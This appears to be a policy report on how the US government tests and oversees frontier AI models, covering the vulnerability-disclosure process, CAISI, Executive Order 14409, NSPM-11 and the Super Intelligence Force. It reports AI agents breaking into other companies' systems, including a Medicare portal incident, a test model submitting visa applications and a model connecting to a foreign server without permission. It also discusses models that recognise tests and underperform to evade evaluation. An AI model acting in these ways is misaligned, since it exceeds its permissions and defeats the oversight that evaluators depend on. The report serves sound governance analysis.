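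AI also changes how likely somebody else is to find the flaw, which is one of the charter's central questions. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of secret flaws generally survived seven years or more. With an average life of seven years and a constant risk, the chance that a flaw becomes known or disappears within a year is 1 − *e*^(−1/7), or about 13%. If the average life fell to six months, the chance would be 1 − *e*^(−2), or about 86%. A yearly review makes sense at the first rate, but at the second, most flaws would become known or disappear before the board reviewed them again.

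Nobody has published a reliable current rate for how often different parties find the same flaw, but Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was seeing more such cases. It cut the time it gives makers to repair serious flaws before publication from 90 days to 30. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, will move to 30 days by 2028 for similar reasons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but its claim is more credible because Google reached the same view. If both are right, Joyce's argument that American disclosures rarely fix flaws that adversaries have also found is now much weaker, because adversaries with similar models will tend to find the same flaws.

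Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure, but not necessarily for releasing everything at once. The board would also need to consider how many repairs users can install in a month, and in what order they should get them. Attackers can study a repair to learn what it fixes and then attack whoever hasn't installed it. In one case in Google's data, they exploited an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its publication. Hurried repairs also cause failures. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that an internal NSA communications system went down in November 2026 while the agency was installing repairs for a flaw found with heavy AI assistance.

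### From one flaw to a whole model

Several parts of the VEP would suit the assessment of an AI model. Departments could base their arguments on a published list of questions, with short deadlines and a stated default. The VEP also reopens a case within one business day when someone exploits a flaw. A similar rule would be useful for AI models, for instance after a report that criminals had used one in an attack.

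Deciding what to do about an AI model is very different from deciding whether to disclose a software flaw. A flaw is one defect in a known product, and the case ends once the maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair. A model has many abilities, and people keep discovering new ones after its release, so blocking one dangerous use leaves the others. A board would need to reopen its decision whenever a new test revealed an ability or a new tool added one, rather than vote once and reconsider a year later.

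The government also holds the information in a VEP case and can act on it alone, whereas a frontier model belongs to a company with customers waiting. The charter's commercial question covers only the embarrassment to the government if its knowledge of a flaw came out. The charter doesn't address the revenue a developer would lose while officials deliberate, or the chance that a foreign competitor would serve those customers instead.

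The release of an AI model can also undo the board's decision to keep a flaw secret. If the model is good at finding flaws, its users may discover some that the NSA has been keeping secret. This gives the NSA its own reason to want early access to such models, and its director decides which models qualify as covered under Executive Order 14409. There is no public evidence that this has influenced the NSA's judgement, but the published records of the VEP wouldn't show it if it had.

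## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and what reaches decision-makers?

The US government relies on AI developers to let it test their models before release. A small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has done most of that testing. In June 2026 President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main decision about models that are good at hacking, and administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

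### The division of labour in 2024

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024), usually called Memorandum 25, divided responsibility for testing frontier models by type of danger and level of secrecy.

| Danger | Who had the task | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own | Commerce, through its AI Safety Institute | Unclassified |
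| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Classified and unclassified |
| Offensive hacking | NSA | Classified |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce, which had to draw up a plan first | Classified |

Testers at the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, could discuss unclassified results freely with a developer. Classified tests can compare a model's answers with secret government information about weapons or foreign hackers, but the testers may then be unable to tell the developer exactly what the model got right.

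Companies dealt mainly with the institute, which also had to warn a developer if any agency found that the developer's model could seriously harm public safety. The Department of Energy had to finish its first tests within 30 days of receiving a model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), since an attacker might also fine-tune it.

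Memorandum 25 also specified who received the results. Agencies had to share theirs with the institute within 30 days. The institute had to test at least two models before their release and report the risks it found to the developers and the president's national security adviser. At least once a year, the institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president through the adviser. They had to summarise their findings, say whether anything needed fixing, and judge whether their testing methods were adequate. A president could use that last judgement to tell whether a model had passed a demanding test or nobody knew how to test it.

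The first annual reports were due in July 2025, six months after Biden left office. The memorandum did not require either office to publish its report. It stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI has no power to demand a model, so it negotiates agreements with developers. In the first two, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

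On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on the same subject, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

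CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together government specialists to develop tests and assess risks jointly. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the announcement from CAISI's parent institute in November 2024, lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's chief AI office
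- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the newcomers.

Although it is called a taskforce, TRAINS has some features of a standing interagency body. It continues from one model to the next and has a single chair, though a member department holds that position. Its founding members were technical and security agencies and did not include State or the Treasury. This suits a group that has to establish what a model can do, because no member is there to defend alliances or markets. But no statute protects its membership, and neither of Trump's June 2026 directives on AI and national security mentions the taskforce.

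CAISI is in a weak position. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his start in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The government has renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

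### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a classified test and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The first clause orders a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The agencies must also set the score, or other threshold, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides which models qualify. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the White House order does not require anyone to send them to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. Memorandum 25 had required regular reports to the president.

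Under the framework in the second clause, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count as a covered model. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who may get it before the public does. If a developer planned to release a model to banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September. The developer and the government choose together which companies get the model before the public, so that operators of power grids or hospitals, for example, can repair their systems first.

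The third clause rules out using this section to require licences. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as export controls.

Victoria Espinel, whose Business Software Alliance represents large software and AI companies, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). The Congressional Research Service, however, warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would create a target for spies and criminals.

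### The clearinghouse

To deal with the software flaws that such models find, an earlier section of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that teams don't scan the same software. It also confirms that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps distribute fixes.

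The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead this work, which resembles what CISA already does. It knows the banks, but the clearinghouse also has to deal with water systems and hospitals. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order also does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Suppose the clearinghouse confirms a flaw that the NSA already uses against a foreign target. The NSA is one of the agencies the Treasury must consult, so it could learn of the finding before the repair goes out. The published order does not say whether the NSA could then ask for a delay.

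### Who has a say

The order gives different offices a say at different stages.

| Office | Designing the test and framework | Deciding that a model is covered | Forming the clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not named | Leads |
| NSA | Joint lead | Decides | Consulted |
| CISA | Joint lead | Consulted | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
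| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted | Not named |
| Commerce, through the head of NIST | Consulted | Not named | Not named |
| State, Energy, Director of National Intelligence | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy. Only he and the heads of the NSA and CISA have named roles at all three stages. He represents the White House chief of staff in the design of the test. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both pushed for security to play a bigger part in testing.

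The order does not name CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing models for the government. The Commerce Department has a say in the design of the test through the head of NIST, who is also CAISI's acting director. But the order names no role for the department when the NSA director decides about a particular model.

Nobody has to consult the State Department, which would have to explain a delay to allies, or the Director of National Intelligence, who could say which foreign groups might use the model. The design agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so these offices could still take part if invited, just as the Commerce Department attends National Security Council meetings only by invitation.

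### Testing for the government's own use

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. The NSA director, acting for the defense secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Their drafts go to the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director for review, with publication to follow only "where appropriate".

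These methods test whether a model works reliably and stays under control, which an army needs to know if it buys one to plan supply routes, whereas the benchmark in the executive order measures how much harm a model could help someone do. A very reliable model can also be very dangerous if someone misuses it. However, the same agencies will do much of both kinds of testing and may be able to use the same computers and staff.

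NSPM-11 also calls for a plan to give national security agencies more computing power, including a test range for AI if Congress provides the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Commerce Department, and its published text gives CAISI no role.

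Unlike Memorandum 25, neither of the June directives assigns anyone to test commercial models for biological, chemical or nuclear danger. CAISI and TRAINS can continue such tests, but the published directives contain no presidential instruction to do so. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which might contain one.

### A finished but unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 and arranged to brief companies on 4 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this but gave no details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article based on Axios reporting. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies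 and Meta had not seen the details of the final version on the morning of the briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the tests already under way.

CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

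The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well on those tasks alone, or to score just below the threshold. This does not justify hiding the whole framework, since the government could publish the deadlines, the protections for trade secrets and how developers can challenge a decision without revealing any tasks. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, which suggests that at least part of the framework could be published safely.

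Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. Because anyone can download their models, these developers can't withdraw one after the government finds a problem, so they need to know the rules before release more than most developers do. A small company that hasn't seen the framework must decide whether to join without knowing what it would be agreeing to.

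The public has also lost its main source of official test results. In June, sources told the Wall Street Journal that Cairncross and other officials had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. By then the framework was three months old, so implementing the order no longer explains the pause well.

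### What a test result can tell an official

A capability test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the result can depend heavily on the number of attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, testers who run the task 20 times have only an 18% chance of seeing a success and will probably report that the model failed, while a criminal who runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Even 20 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

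An official who receives a negative result should therefore ask how many times the testers tried and what they gave the model to work with. The official can't tell from a summary of "did not succeed" alone whether the testers made 20 attempts or 2,000. Testers who have only 30 days may have to choose between trying one task many times and trying many tasks once.

The result also depends on what the developer provides. The developer decides whether to take part and when to offer access, and it may change the model afterwards. If it submits a version with safeguards that block dangerous requests, the testers learn how well the safeguards work but may learn little about what the model could do without them. Testing a version without safeguards shows more of the model's ability but may overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it. Officials need both results, clearly labelled, because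 safeguards can fail and anyone who steals the model can remove them.

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold, and the 30-day access clause would not apply to it. Officials could also mistakenly take the label "covered" to mean that a model is dangerous in general. Hacking was the obvious place to start in 2026 because models were already good at it and testers can check automatically whether an attack works, whereas nobody can safely test advice on a pathogen by carrying it out in full.

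Models can also recognise when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this was becoming more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A model that recognises a test might behave more cautiously than it would with a customer, or do worse on a task than it could. Testers can make the tasks more like real work, check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, or fine-tune it to draw out its full ability. None of these methods is certain to work. Because a model cannot fake a working attack, the problem mostly weakens reassuring results, especially those about how a model will behave when unmonitored.

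Outsiders can't currently tell how well CAISI deals with these problems, because its recent assessments are not public.

### The Medicare portal case

Some dangers appear only when people use a model, or when its developer uses it internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. To learn from such incidents, a government has to hear about them in time.

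An incident involving OpenAI and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, began with access to the portal in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of it in August, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 10 to 15 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI became aware.

A company may need some of that time to work out what happened, and a false alarm would waste officials' time. But before the investigation is complete, the affected government can preserve its computer logs and check whether any records are missing. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process sets a one-business-day limit for flaws under attack. The same limit would suit a preliminary warning about an AI incident, with a full report to follow.

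Executive Order 14409 would not have closed this gap even if the victim had been American. It provides for developers to share models voluntarily before release, but not to report what a model does afterwards. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, not intrusions by AI agents. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its published instructions. If a developer told the NSA about an incident abroad, the executive order would not require the NSA to tell the State Department, which would have to deal with the foreign government.

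### An intelligence agency or a civilian office?

The strongest argument for testing at the NSA is its staff's expertise. They break into and defend computer networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a well-protected target or only in an exercise. They can also compare the model's methods with those of foreign hackers. The agency has secure buildings where it can keep an unreleased model, and it can withhold its test tasks from developers who might train on them.

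Secrecy, however, makes it harder for outsiders to point out mistakes. CAISI, as a civilian office, could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. The Associated Press compares the tests with those of the federal highway safety agency, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. AI testers would have to withhold more than car testers do, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help criminals, but they could still publish a general rating and say how confident they are in it.

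The NSA also has a stake in the results. It may want to use a powerful model itself, and the model might reveal security flaws that the agency is keeping secret. Foreign customers could distrust a product that an American spy agency had examined alone for a month. The NSA's expertise is in computers and communications, so it would be a poor choice to lead tests on pathogens.

OpenAI has argued for giving CAISI more money and responsibility. The company knows the office's work well, but it has an interest in keeping a tester that cannot compel it to do anything. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worries that overzealous testing by any agency could slow releases and hinder innovation. That risk is a reason for short deadlines whichever agency does the testing.

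A civilian office is not automatically independent either. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and the White House has removed CAISI's director and stopped its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be right, since the same officials can choose whether to show the president a finding. The new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, may change CAISI's reporting line again.

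Under Memorandum 25, a civilian office dealt with the companies and ran the unclassified tests, security agencies ran the classified ones, and the civilian office received all the results. Two teams with different methods are less likely to make the same mistake, and that benefit justifies some extra work for the developer. Some Trump administration officials have complained that the executive order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The duplication would be useful if the two groups compared their findings, but the order does not require the NSA to show CAISI its results.

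## Which US bodies join test results to political and military judgement?

No published US directive gives one body the job of combining AI test results with diplomatic, military and commercial advice. Several bodies do part of it. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, comes closest, but its main assignment so far is a single report due in February 2027.

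### The coordination group of 2024

The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, which divided up the testing of frontier models, also created an AI National Security Coordination Group. Its founding members were the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies: State, Defense, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies. The officers from Defense and ODNI co-chaired it. Commerce and the Treasury were not founding members.

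The group looked for ways to align how agencies buy, approve, test and use AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military and classified work. For example, it might agree on practices that let one agency's AI tools exchange data with another's. It had to report to the president's national security adviser every year for at least five years on how well agencies were combining their AI efforts. Its work did not include judging how dangerous a commercial model might be if others used it.

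The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were to give the adviser that information in their yearly test reports. The heads of seven departments and offices, including State, Defense and Commerce, also had to report each year, through the adviser, on their work on AI. The director of the National Economic Council had to coordinate a separate assessment of the American AI industry's competitive strengths.

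An adviser who had all this could compare a worrying test result with the likely damage to a leading industry. But the memorandum did not require any committee to discuss the findings together, so a joint discussion depended on the adviser raising the question with the NSC. The council's Deputies Committee did have to approve and periodically review rules for national security agencies' own use of AI.

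### What NSPM-11 put in its place

NSPM-11 rescinded Memorandum 25 on 5 June 2026, about 18 months after the coordination group was due to form, and named no successor to the group. The new directive is addressed to 15 officials, down from 26 in Memorandum 25. Those left out include the director of the National Economic Council and the commerce secretary, who both know a good deal about what restricting a model would cost.

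The White House directive gives no task to the NSC or its committees and only a few small ones to the national security adviser. If an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly violated the directive's policies, the agency's head must tell the adviser within 30 days. The adviser is also one of four officials who review a joint strategy for managing AI risks, but that strategy concerns the security of the government's own AI systems.

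NSPM-11 requires the intelligence director to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The State Department, in consultation with the director, must develop a strategy for working with allies against these threats and sharing the findings where appropriate. This is the closest the memorandum comes to combining technical and diplomatic judgement. But the clause covers only foreign AI, and most frontier developers are American. If a model made in California alarmed Japanese banks, the clause would not give the State Department a role in the response.

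NSPM-11 also gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office until 3 September to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The committee is a standing body that a presidential directive created under another name in 1990. The Defense Department chairs it, and State, the Treasury and Commerce have seats. Formally, it has much of what a body for assessing AI would need, but its expertise is in protecting government computers. Its policy might cover what the Army should check before installing a model, but not whether the developer should delay selling that model to the public.

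Without an assigned forum, influence depends more on personal access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. One source considered him more reasonable than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had publicly shown disdain for Anthropic. Going to a sympathetic cabinet member can be quick, but a president who hears about a danger from one secretary may hear only that department's view of how to respond.

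### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after ordering federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. He said the force would coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It would also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

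The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the force. He has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the defense under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to the Hindustan Times. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

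Press accounts of the charter do not mention seats for the secretaries of State, the Treasury or Commerce. The accounts may be incomplete, and the chair could presumably invite any of the three secretaries. Rice knows diplomacy well, but she can't speak for the current State Department. CISA was also absent when Trump announced the task force (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

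If these accounts are close to complete, the force has strong links to the military and the intelligence agencies but weak links to the officials who deal with allies, banks and exporters. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the force would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". This will be harder if some of those factions are not represented on it.

Technical knowledge is another gap. All four leaders have law degrees, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton studied engineering before law and later chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor helped run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. This experience should help them negotiate with companies, but they will need others to tell them what a model can do. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to send the force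 its test results, but NSPM-11 directs Kupor's office to start building a reserve of outside AI specialists whom agencies could call on.

As chair, Clayton leads the group that recommends AI policy, an unusual role for an intelligence director. The director has no vote on the NSC and no policy role in foreign investment reviews. If Clayton's force recommended voluntary reporting of AI incidents and his analysts later found that companies were hiding them, the analysts would be telling their own chief that his policy had failed.

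There is still a reasonable case for choosing Clayton as chair. His office has no industry to promote and can draw on every US intelligence agency. A chair from Commerce or Defense would have a more obvious stake. The risk would be smaller if someone else presented the intelligence estimate to the force and recorded any dissent.

### The report and the risk study

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

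The force's report must assess both the risks of AI and the possible harm from excessive regulation, and must also cover cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The force will also examine whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

The force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and industry leaders, for a separate study of AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". If the council finishes early enough, the force could settle the facts before arguing about regulation. The study also covers biological dangers, which the benchmark in Executive Order 14409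 leaves out.

The council's membership is a problem. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's appointees in March included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies have a large financial interest in how the government controls AI models. According to the American Institute of Physics, the latest members seem more narrowly focused on technology development than their predecessors. Sacks, whom the White House named as one of its two co-chairs, is also an outside participant in the force that will receive the study.

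A study of whether developers can control their models should not rely mainly on people who run or invest in AI companies, even though industry leaders know things that officials do not and federal law requires outside panels to be balanced and protected from improper influence. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing office could give the council their results, and the study could list any points on which they disagreed with it.

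### Warnings without penalties

Around the time of the first meeting, the force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). But the attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the force has no announced power to penalise a company that ignores it.

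On 12 November, task force members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report cyberattacks carried out with AI. Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered ways for infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

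The question of legal protection was urgent because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats, was due to expire in December. Infobae pointed out in *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) that the government did not say in its statement whether the new protection would replace that law or whether reporting would be voluntary.

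Legal protection matters just as much for AI developers. AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 weeks or months afterwards, and some only because independent researchers had found them first. A developer that expects a report to lead to a lawsuit has a reason to wait for its lawyers, but removing all consequences may leave it little reason to prevent the next incident. Other industries often compromise by protecting prompt reporting while still punishing concealment, but the force has not announced such a rule.

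### The White House accord

The force also deals with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and the AI industry. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it on 29 September. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Microsoft, which agreed to a testing arrangement with the Commerce Department in May, is not among the signatories.

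When Trump announced the force, it had no stated role in enforcing the accord. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, have since taken charge of a working group on the accord. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates for several commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls in place and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

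These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. They also fall before the force's own deadline, so Clayton can report which companies kept their promises. But each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that has already produced weak "external" audits of AI. None of the announced commitments requires a company to show the government what the auditor found, so the most informative results might reach the company's directors but not officials.

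At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment of recent discoveries by AI companies relevant to cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and payments. They said these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Public judgements of this kind about what AI can do are rare. The wording of this one leaves room for a serious threat that takes a year to develop, or for an immediate threat to a few important systems. The published summary gives no probability and mentions no dissent. The companies were repeating an assessment of their own industry's discoveries, so their agreement adds little independent support.

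### Task forces inside single departments

A memorandum of 13 October created the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on 5 November. According to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, the task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevents offices from working against each other, recommends enforcement priorities and advises on legislation. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

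Two senior Justice Department officials, acting for the attorney general, co-chair the task force. Its members come from parts of the department such as the FBI and the National Security Division. They can add evidence of how criminals and foreign agents misuse AI in practice, which capability tests lack. But their connection to Clayton's force may make developers wary of reporting incidents to it. The two bodies would need to agree on when a safety report can be used as evidence in a prosecution.

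Congress created a third body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other members are senior civilian and military officials. It must forecast how AI will develop, study what rival countries are doing and propose how the Defense Department should adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

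The steering committee brings technical forecasts and military judgement together at a senior level. An official who expects AI agents to run cyberattacks without human help can present that forecast to the people responsible for military plans. Because a statute created the committee, a president cannot abolish it by memorandum. But everyone on it belongs to the same department, so it is poorly placed to judge how restricting a model would affect allies or American companies. The department also wants the most capable models, and NSPM-11 requires it to adopt them without delay.

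The table compares these bodies by the four features of a standing interagency advisory body.

| Body | Permanent | Fixed membership | Central chair | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination group under Memorandum 25 | Planned for at least five years, ended in 2026 | Yes, by presidential memorandum | No, two co-chairs | Yes |
| Committee on National Security Systems | Yes | Yes, by presidential directive | Yes, from Defense | No, it issues policy |
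| Super Intelligence Force | Uncertain beyond its 120-day report | By charter, with no full public list | Yes, the intelligence director | Yes |
| Justice Department task force | No announced end date | Only Justice Department offices | No, two co-chairs | Partly, as it also coordinates cases |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Until the end of 2027 | Yes, by statute, but only from Defense | No, two co-chairs | Yes |

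Only the Committee on National Security Systems is clearly permanent, and it has a different job. The chair of the Super Intelligence Force has direct access to the president, so the Force is the body most likely to influence a decision about a model. Its membership and future are also the hardest for outsiders to establish.

### The argument for a light structure

NSPM-11 attributes the government's slow adoption of AI, while competitors moved ahead, to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the directive as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump considers staying ahead of China and protecting AI's economic gains more important than public fears about it, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). He also argues that AI companies are already policing themselves.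 Clayton's office favours voluntary standards over mandatory restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

The complaint about bureaucracy is partly justified. Memorandum 25 required at least ten reports a year to go to the national security adviser, or through the adviser to the president, and none had to combine the others' findings. A small group that meets the companies directly can probably act faster than eleven chief AI officers with two co-chairs. But NSPM-11 could have cut the number of reports and kept the few that gave the president the testers' findings.

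Clayton has pointed to financial regulation as a model because the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked with the industry to develop ways to measure risk. The comparison supports a voluntary approach less than it seems to, because those regulators can inspect firms and impose binding rules, and banks know they may face consequences if they refuse to cooperate. The Super Intelligence Force has no such powers, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

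Members of Congress have criticised the force mainly for being temporary and weak. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just good publicity. Both are Democrats with political reasons to criticise it. Still, a presidential memorandum ended the coordination group with one sentence, which supports Trahan's point about durability.

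In another letter, dated 17 November and published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), members of Congress ask Clayton to expand the force's work. They want him to bring AI developers, cybersecurity companies and infrastructure operators together with CISA, the national laboratories and the Commerce Department's standards institute. They also want the institute to write standards for defensive AI tools and CISA to help hospitals, banks and small businesses adopt them. Both agencies have the relevant expertise but no reported seat on the force.

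An example in the letter shows why test results need to be combined with other kinds of judgement. Researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, reported that a Chinese-made Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission. The letter acknowledges that this does not prove malicious intent. Engineers could repeat the test and find out what the model was trying to send. Intelligence analysts might know who controls the server, and diplomats and trade officials could estimate how China would respond to a ban. Cohere competes with Qwen's maker, which is a good reason for a government laboratory to repeat the test before anyone discusses a ban.

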